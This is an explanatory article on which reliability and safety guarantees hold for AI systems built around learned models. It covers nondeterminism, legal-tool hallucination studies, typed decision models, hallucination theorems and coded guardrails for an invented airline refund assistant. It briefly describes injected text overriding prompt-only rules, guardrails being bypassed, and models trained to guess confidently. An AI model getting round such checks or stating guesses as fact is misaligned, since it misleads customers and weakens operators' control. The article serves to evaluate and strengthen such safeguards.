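# What can be guaranteed when every safety component is a learned model

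## What a guarantee is made of

A guarantee about an AI system is a statement, backed by evidence, that the system's behaviour will have some property in stated cases and under stated conditions. Engineers have long given such guarantees for aircraft software and reactor controls. They are harder to give for AI systems because much of the behaviour comes from statistical models that nobody wrote out line by line, and the components that should catch a model's mistakes are often statistical models too. Companies still sell these systems with promises such as "zero hallucinations" or "deterministic protection". Whether a company can keep such a promise depends on exactly what the promise covers and which component has to enforce it.

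### Learned models, fixed rules and determinism

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs match many examples well enough. Large language models, which produce text one small piece (a "token") at a time, are learned models, and so is a spam filter fitted to old emails. A fixed rule is a condition in code or logic that a person can read and that always gives the same verdict on the same facts, such as "if the refund exceeds $50, wait for an employee's approval".

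*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same line, between "neural" and "symbolic" guardrails, which are components that screen what an AI system takes in or does. It classifies a guardrail as neural if a language model wrote its code, even if it runs as ordinary code. This seems right for code that a model writes afresh at each request. But a rule that a model drafted once, and that people then read and froze, is still a fixed rule, and the remaining doubt is whether it is the right one.

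Deterministic means giving the same output for the same input. A deterministic function can still be wrong: a program could answer "refundable" to every ticket number, whether or not the ticket is refundable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. Its consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes over several runs of a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

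Language models are often not even repeatable. Operators can remove the randomness from a model's choice of tokens by setting its "temperature" to zero, so that it always takes the most probable one. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models on eight tasks, ten times each, at settings that should have removed all variation, and accuracy still differed by up to 15% between runs. Horace He traced the main cause in September 2025, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of addition can change the result. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can alter that order. The tiny numerical difference can then change which of two almost equally probable tokens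 the model picks.

Horace He sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both correct. With arithmetic routines that keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but if the model's most likely answer had been a wrong city, all 1,000 would have given that city.

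A guarantee also depends on what counts as the input. *Dating the Model* (2026) treats a language model as strictly a deterministic function, provided the entire configuration stays identical. But the configuration includes the hardware, the numerical precision and even today's date, which an operator may insert into hidden instructions, and customers of a hosted model control little of this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy at temperature zero varied by up to 9% with the number and type of processors and the batch size. In tests reported in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), removing randomness made two agents more reliable and a third less so.

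A business usually needs much less than the full text to be the same on every run. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) let the model's output vary. Before the run, they fix the set of properties that later steps use, the conditions a result must meet before it takes effect, and the configuration of the task, including the prompt and the model version. They treat two results as equivalent if they agree on those properties. For a refund, the properties might be the ticket, the amount and the approval, while the wording of the apology may differ.

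### An airline's refund assistant

An invented airline has a refund assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day. A language model answers each customer's question or claim and, if the answer is that money is due, issues a refund order with an amount. A learned checker, trained on past answers that employees had marked good or bad, approves or blocks each answer. A rule in code between the language model and the payment system requires human approval for refunds above $50. Hong and colleagues give this rule as an example of a constraint a business might set.

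### The six elements

A complete guarantee for this assistant, or for any part of it, has six elements: the event promised, the cases covered, the conditions assumed, the confidence, the evidence, and what happens if the guarantee fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires only three things for a valid reliability claim: a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The longer list is useful because sellers can emphasize some elements and omit others, and confidence and the response to failure are easy to omit.

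The event is what must happen or must never happen. The $50 rule could be meant to guarantee that no single refund order above $50 reaches the payment system without approval, or that no customer receives more than $50 without approval. Two unapproved $40 orders on the same ticket would each pass the rule but together break the second guarantee. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in Codewhale, a coding assistant. Before running a model's reply, the program checks only that it contains code, not that anyone approved running it.

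They found such gaps to be common. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model. In 82% of these places the program ran checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement of the task. An AI system listed the requirements from a description of the task, without seeing the code, and people reviewed each step. The 5.3% therefore depends on that system's interpretation of what the task needs. Still, the presence of a check is poor evidence that it checks the promised event.

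The definition of the event must also specify whether declining to answer counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the case to a person. That is sensible for safety, but an assistant that blocks every answer never gives a wrong one, and it would be useless to an airline that bought it. A guarantee about wrong answers therefore also needs a figure for how many good answers get through.

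The cases a guarantee covers and its confidence are best explained together, because people confuse them. In the three statements compared below, P(x) means "the promised property holds for request x".

"Every input" means that P(x) holds for all x in some set, which may be all possible inputs or a smaller set with a precise description. A single counterexample refutes the guarantee, whether it is the most common request, a bizarre one that arrives once in ten years, or one composed by an attacker.

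"99% of inputs" means that P(x) holds with probability at least 0.99 for a request drawn at random from a stated population, such as the requests of an ordinary month. At 10,000 requests a day, this allows about a hundred failures daily. All of them could fall on customers who write in Portuguese, and the 99% would still be true. An attacker who finds one failing request and sends it repeatedly has changed the population, so the figure no longer applies.

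"95% confident that at least 99%" adds something else. Nobody observes the true share of good outcomes. Testers observe a sample, and a sample can be lucky. The 95% describes the method by which they get from the sample to the claim: if they repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples, the method would claim more than the truth in at most 5% of the repetitions. So the 99% is about requests and the 95% is about the luck of the test. It is a mistake to multiply the two, or to read the statement as "95% of requests are fine". The two-number form is standard in industry: ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data*, from the international standards body, gives procedures for intervals that contain at least a chosen proportion of a population at a chosen confidence level. (Language models can also attach a "confidence" to a single answer. That is an output of the model, and it needs testing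 like any other output.)

The next part of a guarantee is its conditions. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write a guarantee as a contract that pairs an assumption A about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee G about the agent. In their example, which also concerns refunds, A is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and G is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The agent meets the contract if each of its possible behaviours either satisfies G or falls outside A (B ⊆ G ∪ not-A, where B is the set of its behaviours). So if the policy service supplies wrong limits, the agent can pay out any sum and the contract still holds. Their monitoring software blocks the action whether the assumption fails or the guarantee is broken, but it reports the two separately so that the operator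 knows where to look.

Every method has this element. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a programme for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In this programme, the guarantee can be a proof covering all inputs, but the proof is always relative to a model of the world. If the world differs from that model in a way that matters, the proof remains valid and the system may still do harm.

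As for evidence, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, separates worst-case guarantees from probabilistic ones. According to the report, worst-case guarantees need formal verification and scale badly to large systems, while probabilistic ones are more feasible but can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs. The report also states that testing gives no formal guarantee. That is true of the usual test suite, whose cases engineers choose themselves, but tests on random samples from a stated population can support a probabilistic guarantee for that population. Either way, the evidence applies to only one configuration. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, so an airline that swaps its language model in March cannot rely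 on the failure rate it measured in February.

The last element is what happens when the promised event does not occur. Failure rates alone are a poor guide to this because some failures do far more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity but keep the result out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the rest. They point to civil aviation, where the target of one error per billion flight hours applies specifically to catastrophic errors. The refund assistant can fix a clumsy answer with a second email, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Mandl and colleagues conclude that if nobody can reverse or compensate for an effect, the control may have to come before it.

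### What each part of the assistant can carry

The rule in code can guarantee that no refund order above $50 goes to the payment system without approval, whatever the customer typed and whatever the language model produced. This holds only if every order passes through the rule and the amount the rule checks is the amount the bank pays. The guarantee does not cover whether the approving employee chose well or whether the customer was owed anything.

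The same sentence placed in the language model's instructions would guarantee far less. Weng and colleagues rank constraints by what can break them. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. One that code checks fails only if the check has a bug. One that rests on a missing capability, such as a payment tool the model cannot reach, does not fail unless somebody grants the capability. Hong and colleagues compared prompted rules with coded checks on 50 airline customer-service tasks. With the airline's rules only in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of runs and the newer GPT-5 in 20%, with another 10% of the GPT-5 runs unresolved. With coded checks the figure was zero by design, since the checks reject every call that violates a rule, provided the programmers wrote them correctly.

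The airline can make no such promise about the language model's answers. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the requirements in three sets of agent tasks, and "no hallucination" was among the rest. The airline can promise only a rate over a population, with a confidence level and a test to support it.

The learned checker is in the same position, although it outputs only "approve" or "block". It can lower the share of bad answers that reach customers, and the airline can measure by how much. It cannot reduce that share to zero, because it was also fitted to data. If the checker is small enough, a mathematical proof can sometimes show that its verdict stays the same for every input in a narrow set, such as all small changes to one message. A guarantee for the whole assistant has to combine these parts, and the $50 rule gives certainty only about the event it checks.

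| Kind of guarantee | Example for the assistant | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for the same input | A repeated question gets an identical answer | Control of the whole configuration, and repeated runs that agree |
| Every input, through a fixed rule | No order above $50 goes out unapproved | The code, and proof that no order can bypass it |
| Every input in a stated set, for a learned model | Small changes to a given message never alter the checker's verdict | A mathematical proof for that exact model and set |
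| A success rate on average | Screened answers are right at a stated rate over all requests | Labelled cases that resemble the requests to come |
| At least a stated share, with stated confidence | 95% confident that at least 99% of answers are right | A random sample from the stated population, and a count of failures |
| A stated response to failure | Staff can stop a wrong payment within the hour | Trials in which staff cause the failure and time the response |

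## Establishing what the claim says: "zero hallucinations" and its variants

A promise of "zero hallucinations" doesn't specify which errors it rules out, because people use the word "hallucination" for several different failures. An output can conflict with the model's training data, with the text the user supplied, or with the facts. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found sellers of legal software using the word inconsistently. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, seemed to mean only the invention of a case or statute, so a product could meet that standard and still misreport real cases. Another executive there meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false.

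To judge a promise such as "zero hallucinations", a reader has to restate it as a claim that some observation could refute. The restated claim is usually much narrower than the slogan, and it may well be true.

### LexisNexis and the word "linked"

LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, introduced a research assistant called Lexis+ AI in October 2023. When a lawyer types a question, software searches the company's collection of cases and statutes, and a language model writes an answer from the documents found. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lawyers had good reason to worry about invented citations, since a New York lawyer had recently faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

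The word "linked" limits what that phrase promises. Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, told LawNext, a site that covers legal technology, in 2024 that a linked citation is one the user can open through a hyperlink. A citation without a link is one that LexisNexis could not validate against its own collection, and the product marks it as such. Pfeifer also reordered the phrase to "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which makes it slightly clearer that the promise excludes citations without links.

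The claim means that every linked citation in Lexis+ AI leads to a real document in the company's collection. A single link to a nonexistent document would refute it. A fixed rule could enforce it, because ordinary code can look up a citation in a database and omit the link if it finds no match.

But the restated claim does not cover whether the document supports the sentence beside it, or whether the answer is right. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case with a real citation and attributed the case to Wilgarten. In another answer it cited a real and valid case, but repeated that case's description of an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had since overruled. Both answers are consistent with the promise about links. Magesh and colleagues remark that a tool that links to *Brown v. Board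 of Education* in reply to every question would be consistent with it too.

### What the Stanford study measured

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, define hallucination much more broadly. They count a response as a hallucination if any part of it is false or if it cites a source that does not support what it says. A refusal or a correct statement without a citation counts as incomplete. To count as accurate, a response must be correct and properly sourced.

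The study used 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam materials, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the study and the questions in March 2024, before running any of them, so that they could not later select the questions that made a product look bad. They then pasted each question into the products and graded the answers by hand.

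The results below are for the products of spring 2024. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, of all questions | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 | nearly half |

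Ask Practical Law AI has about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI if one divides by all the questions, but a rate more than twice as high if one divides only by the questions properly answered. Neither calculation is wrong, so a seller can choose between them. The comparison also depends on whether errors are counted per answer or per word. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, and one false statement makes the whole answer count as an error, whatever its length. Counting errors per word would considerably narrow the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI.

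These rates apply to the researchers' 202 questions, which were not a random sample of what lawyers ask. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds that resemble lawyers' ordinary work, so trick questions did not inflate the rates. Disagreement between graders is a bigger problem. When a fourth grader independently assessed 48 of the responses using the written criteria, the grades agreed in 85.4% of cases. That is respectable for legal judgments, but it means two careful graders would differ on about one answer in seven, so a seller who promised zero hallucinations under this definition would have trouble showing it.

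The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without a legal database, and all three legal tools hallucinated less often. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages a model from saying that it is unsure. The comparison may somewhat overstate the legal tools' advantage as a result.

### The companies' replies

Pfeifer told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. His first point is partly fair. A 17% rate of false or badly sourced answers does not refute a promise about links, and Magesh and colleagues accept that the promise can be true in the narrowest sense, but they object that "hallucination-free" leads a buyer to expect more. Pfeifer added that LexisNexis had released an improved version in late April 2024. The researchers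 had finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April, so their figures do not cover that version, let alone the products on sale in late 2026.

The first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and templates. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong tool for questions about case law. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the right one. The company then granted access, and the researchers added Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in May. It gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, which supported the objection, but it also had the highest share of hallucinations of the three legal tools.

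An executive's remark that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" became part of the same argument. At the end of the full quotation, which LawNext printed, the executive said the company did not often see a made-up case name or statute. The remark may well be true if "hallucinations" means made-up cases and statutes, but it is far from true if the word covers any false statement.

### Jev, a model that "can't hallucinate"

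In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that does not write text. The company's founder writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that Jev "*can't* hallucinate" because its possible outputs are "defined in advance". TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three kinds of question that a program can ask Jev. Choice asks for one option from a list, Score asks for a rating on a scale, and Noul asks how likely a statement is to be true, as a number from 0 to 1.

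Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, set out what this design guarantees for Choice questions. The program supplies some text (the "state"), a question, and a list of options, each with a short name and a definition. The model computes a score z for each option and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(option i) = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all listed options)

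Jev answers with the most probable option on a list. Anything outside the list has a probability of zero, so the answer is on the list for every input. This would hold even if someone replaced all of the model's learned numbers with random ones. Jev's internals are secret, so this account of it rests on TypeSafe's documentation. Sun and colleagues describe the same construction in two similar models, Laya and Open-Jev, whose learned numbers are public.

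The German journalist Patrick Cornelißen notes in *Jev* (2026) that TypeSafe itself describes its zero as a result of the enforced format, not as a measurement. The promise concerns the form of an answer. If the refund assistant's learned checker were a model like Jev, it would always return "approve" or "block", never a paragraph of text or a misspelt "aprove". It could still approve a wrong answer, and the software that receives its output would not detect the error.

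Sun and colleagues showed that a model's output can have the correct form and still be wrong. They tested models on 1,200 yes/no decisions, such as whether a person should inspect a log of an AI agent's work. Normally "yes" was defined as "A human should inspect this run" and "no" as the opposite. They then swapped the two definitions, stated the new pairing in the input, and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions would keep its decision and return the other name. Jev kept the name, and so reversed its decision, in 32.5% of cases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case, fell from 71.3% to 51.6%, where guessing would give 50%. With the neutral names "0" and "1", only 2.1% of decisions changed. Laya reversed 76.9% of its decisions under "yes" and "no". The models made no type errors in any of these runs.

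Defining "yes" to mean no is a stress test, since few programmers would do it. Jev scored 71.3% in the more ordinary case, where the names and definitions agreed. More than a quarter of those decisions were wrong, which a buyer who heard "can't hallucinate" would hardly expect.

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, tested Jev on messages of a kind it is likely to receive in business, asking it to sort them into 77 categories. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, while its average stated confidence was 88.1%. It gave 41% of its answers with a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right, which leaves about 13 that were wrong. For 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero, so a program that fell back on Jev's second choice would not have found it either. A high probability also doesn't protect a decision against small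 changes in the input. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that a single typo can change a decision that a model of this type had made with a probability of 0.9999.

TypeSafe measures Jev's accuracy against a different reference point, the average answer of two leading language models, according to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026). Agreement with those models is useful to know, but all three can be wrong together. *Typed Decision Models* reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. The independent papers found clear gains in speed and cost, and lower accuracy than the best language models on harder tasks. Tang and Zheng warn that nine days of work on one version is early evidence.

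The guarantee of form still has practical value. A missing bracket can break software that parses free text, and Jev eliminates that failure. Cornelißen considers a well-formed wrong value with an accurate probability easier to handle than text that only sometimes parses. The word "hallucinate" is the problem, because most buyers take it to be about truth. "Never returns a value outside your list" would be accurate and would still advertise the product's real advantage.

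A list also brings a risk, because the model has to return one of the options even when none fits. If the airline's system has only the options "refund due" and "no refund due", a customer who asks about a lost suitcase will be told whether a refund is due. Adding "neither" to the list helps, provided the model returns it when it should.

### Is zero attainable?

Mathematicians have proved that hallucination is inevitable, but each theorem depends on assumptions that a product may not meet. The theorems are therefore not enough to dismiss every claim of zero hallucinations, although some engineers use them that way.

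Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate what, where and when. Suppose a training corpus contains many true statements about people's lunches, and half of them occur exactly once. The standard Good-Turing estimate then implies that about half of the lunch statements in the next batch of text will be new. A calibrated model, in the sense used here, generates statements about as often as they occur in natural text, so about half of its lunch statements must also be absent from the corpus. The model cannot tell which of the absent statements are true, and vastly more of them are false than true, so nearly all of its new statements will be false.

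In the simplest version, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that occur exactly once in them, divided by n. Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from the frequencies in natural text. If M is 20%, miscalibration is 5%, the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods is 1 to 100,000, and n is one million, the hallucination rate must be at least 20% − 5% − 0.3% − 0.7% = 14%.

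The assumptions are strict. The documents are independent draws from a world that does not change, and each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. Unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The model generates text without a prompt. Some of these conditions favor the model, since real training data contain errors, and dropping them would probably make hallucination worse. Others are essential to the proof. For people's birthdays there are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82%, and the bound is usually negative and therefore uninformative. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without one of the regularity assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound is uninformative.

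Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Developers can give up calibration, as they do when they train a model further to make it more truthful. The argument also does not apply to facts that appear many times in the corpus, or to facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Above all, it does not apply when a system can compare an answer with a source document and filter out the mistakes it finds. Legal research with RAG partly fits this last case. The 2024 results suggest that the comparison was the hard part, since a tool has to identify what a court held before it can check a statement about the holding.

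*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), gives a more general bound that also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". The idea is to connect writing with judging. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain errors. Build a test in which half the items come from the training data, all valid, and half are random members of E. Then use the language model as a judge: it calls a text valid if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. In the version without prompts,

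err ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error. The term δ is the difference between the probability that the model and the training data give to the texts judged valid, and it is a measure of miscalibration.

The bound follows from counting the errors the judge accepts and the valid texts it rejects. The judge accepts a text only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates errors at least a tenth of the time. If the valid texts it rejects make up a tenth of the training data, the model must give all rejected texts a total probability of about a tenth, to within δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors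 each make up half of the judge's test. So a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones, however good its style.

This result concerns base models, which have learned only to imitate a body of text, and the proof again assumes error-free training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that some models make no errors at all, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that only repeats random documents from an error-free corpus. Training does not produce these models because they imitate natural language badly. But a business that needs correct answers on a narrow subject doesn't particularly need a system that imitates natural language well. It can accept many refusals, or restrict the system to a fixed list of statements that people have approved. Such a list guarantees that the statements are true, but a true statement can still be the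 wrong reply to a particular customer.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why commercial models guess so much after further training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores will get a model that guesses. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday "if you know" and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This argument is about incentives, and developers could change the scoring at any time.

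*Hallucination Is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) has the most sweeping title. It defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the output of a "ground truth" function that gives the correct answer to every possible question. The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. It lists all the models a computer could run and all the questions, then constructs a ground truth whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one question. The proof requires almost nothing of the models except that they are computable and that a procedure can list them, but it relies on a ground truth built specifically to make them wrong, over an unlimited set of questions. It gives no hallucination rate and does not identify any question about refunds or case law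 that a model must get wrong. Its definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because that differs from the correct answer, although most buyers would not call it one.

These theorems don't rule out a system that makes no false statements about one airline's refund policy, but they give no reason to believe that a particular system is that accurate. They do make it very hard to defend the claim that a language model never states a falsehood when it answers freely on any subject and seldom declines. A seller who makes that claim should be able to explain which of the theorems' assumptions doesn't hold for the product, and saying that it uses RAG is not enough.

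### Restating a claim in four steps

Suppose a vendor offers the airline a replacement for its refund assistant and claims the replacement has "zero hallucinations". The airline can make this claim testable by settling four points with the vendor.

1. Define the event. The definition should let a person decide from one answer, and the documents it refers to, whether a failure has occurred. "The answer gives a refund amount, condition or deadline that differs from the policy in force that day" is a usable definition. "The answer is misleading" is not, until someone writes down what misleads. Two people should grade the same fifty answers separately, because a definition on which they often disagree cannot support a rate close to zero.

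2. Name the denominator. The vendor may be counting failures per question, per answered question, per sentence or per citation. Amazon's "99%" for its logic-based checks raises the same question of what the percentage is a percentage of.

3. List the exclusions. Adjectives such as "linked", "verified" or "supported" often contain them. The airline should ask what happens to everything the adjective leaves out, and whether customers will see it. Languages, attachments and old tickets are other likely exclusions.

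4. Ask whether a refusal counts as success. If it does, the vendor should also state the share of questions that receive a proper answer.

The vendor may reply, "Every refund amount the assistant displays is identical to an amount in your fare database for that ticket." This is a much weaker guarantee than zero hallucinations, since the amount could belong to the wrong leg of the journey, but ordinary code can enforce it and one counterexample would refute it. Or the vendor may promise that at most 1% of the assistant's answers in an ordinary month will conflict with the policy, and that the assistant will answer at least 80% of questions. The airline would need to test both figures on a sample of its own customers' questions.

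## Finding which protections are fixed rules

A vendor's product diagram usually shows several protections around the language model, with names such as "policy engine", "guardrail" and "verifier". Any of these can be a fixed rule or a learned model. To find out which, the airline can follow one request through the product and check, at each step, which component decides, what information it uses, and where that information came from.

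### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that her flight left nine hours late and asks for $180 back. The language model reads the message, looks up the ticket, and produces an answer and a refund order. The learned checker approves the answer. Code then checks whether the refund exceeds $50 and, because it does, holds the order until an employee approves it. The payment service then sends the money.

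The only fixed rule here is the comparison with $50. It works even if the language model misreads the policy on delays and the learned checker misses the mistake. But the guarantee holds only if every order passes through the rule and the rule checks the amount that the bank pays.

In security engineering, complete mediation means that a trusted component must validate every request against the policy, with no way to bypass it (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, 2026). The airline could easily break this condition without noticing. A rebooking tool might refund fare differences directly, or a nightly program might resend failed payments, and neither would show up in the code of the $50 rule. To find such bypasses, the airline has to list every program and person with credentials for the payment service. The simplest remedy is to give the credentials only to the check, so that the payment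 service rejects orders from anywhere else.

A mismatch between the amount the rule checks and the amount the bank pays is just as easy to overlook. If an order states $45 per passenger and the ticket covers three passengers, the rule checks $45 and the bank pays $135. The promise also fails if anything can change an order after an employee has approved it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) mentions a real mismatch between what a rule checks and what happens. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, made its deterministic permission check repeat the same error every time, comparing only the first part of a compound command with the list of forbidden commands.

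Meeting both conditions doesn't make $50 the right limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what its owners intended.

### When a learned model supplies the facts

Suppose the airline adds a second rule that lets the assistant pay compensation for denied boarding only if the record contains the fact "the customer was denied boarding". The code reads a yes/no field and blocks the payment if the field is "no".

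If gate staff fill in that field, the promise is as reliable as their records. But a vendor may prefer to have the language model fill it in from the customer's letter, to avoid connecting another database. The code still gives the same verdict for the same field value, but the airline can now promise only "no compensation unless the model concluded that the airline had denied the customer boarding". A customer who writes "they left me standing at the gate" may have lost her seat to overbooking or may have arrived late. If 200 claims a day come from customers who simply arrived late, and the model enters "yes" for 2% of them, the airline pays four unjustified claims a day even though the code applies the rule correctly.

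*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) draws this boundary explicitly for its own system, which turns each action of an AI agent into a record with fixed fields, such as the sensitivity of the data and the affiliation of the recipient. Software copies some fields from the agent's log, and a language model fills in others from free text. Code then applies rules to the record. Nguyen and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only once the record has been filled in. They instruct the model to enter "unknown" when the text doesn't settle a field. The airline could do the same and treat "unknown" as "no", although this helps only when the model correctly identifies the fields that the text leaves unsettled.

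The dependence on a model can be hard to spot. In the airline tests by Hong and colleagues, a coded check allows a cancellation only if the user's ID matches the ticket owner's. The original cancellation tool took only a ticket number, so the researchers added the user's ID as a second input, which the language model supplies. The comparison is exact, but the cancellation will pass the check if the model enters the owner's ID instead of the actual user's. Six of the 16 airline tools needed extra inputs of this kind. An airline can prevent such false matches by taking the ID from the customer's login, which the model cannot change.

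| Protection | What decides | Where the facts come from | What the airline can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 rule | Code | The order the payment service will carry out | Every input, if no path goes round the rule |
| Denied-boarding rule, using gate records | Code | Gate staff | Every input, as far as the records are right |
| Denied-boarding rule, using the letter | Code | A language model's reading of the letter | A failure rate, after testing |
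| Learned checker | Learned model | The answer and the ticket | A failure rate, after testing |
| "Never refund more than $50 without approval" in the prompt | Language model | The conversation | A failure rate, after testing |

### What "deterministic" can cover

A vendor that advertises "deterministic protection" may mean fixed rules, or it may mean a learned checker run at temperature zero. On an ordinary shared server, temperature zero does not even make the output repeatable, as the 80 different answers about Feynman showed.

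Thinking Machines found that this variation comes from the way the software divides work among the graphics processor's cores. When a batch contains many requests, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. When it contains few, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions and can slightly change the result. Engineers often blame the processor instead, on the theory that its cores finish in an unpredictable order. But producing an answer normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, and Thinking Machines got identical results when it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor.

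The server as a whole is therefore deterministic, because the same set of simultaneous requests would produce the same answers. This is useless to its customers, since each controls only one request in the set.

Fixing the order of additions, which made all the Feynman answers identical, slows the model down. In a test by Thinking Machines, a small model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, though neither had been optimised much. A vendor that runs its own servers can offer repeatable output if it accepts slower answers.

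Repeatability helps the airline because if the learned checker approves a bad refund, an engineer can reproduce the mistake and study it. But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong, and it can change when one word of the request changes. A better test of a "deterministic" protection is to ask the vendor for the rule in writing and work out the verdicts for a few cases by hand. This is possible only with a fixed rule, because finding out a learned checker's verdict requires running the model, even at temperature zero.

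### How much of a policy rules can enforce

Some products rely on learned checkers because nobody tried to write rules. To investigate how much rules could do, Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University first reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the safety and security of AI agents. In 49 of them (61%), the agent receives no safety or security requirements and has to rely on common sense. Another 19 (24%) give only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". So 85% of the benchmarks contain no verifiable requirement, and the airline can't tell from a good score on one of them which rule a product obeyed. Seven benchmarks had verifiable requirements, and five were unclear.

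Five of those seven set rules for everything the agent does, and all five concern agents with one narrow job, such as airline customer service. This is encouraging for the refund assistant, because listing what must never happen is much easier when an agent has sixteen tools than when it can do anything on a computer.

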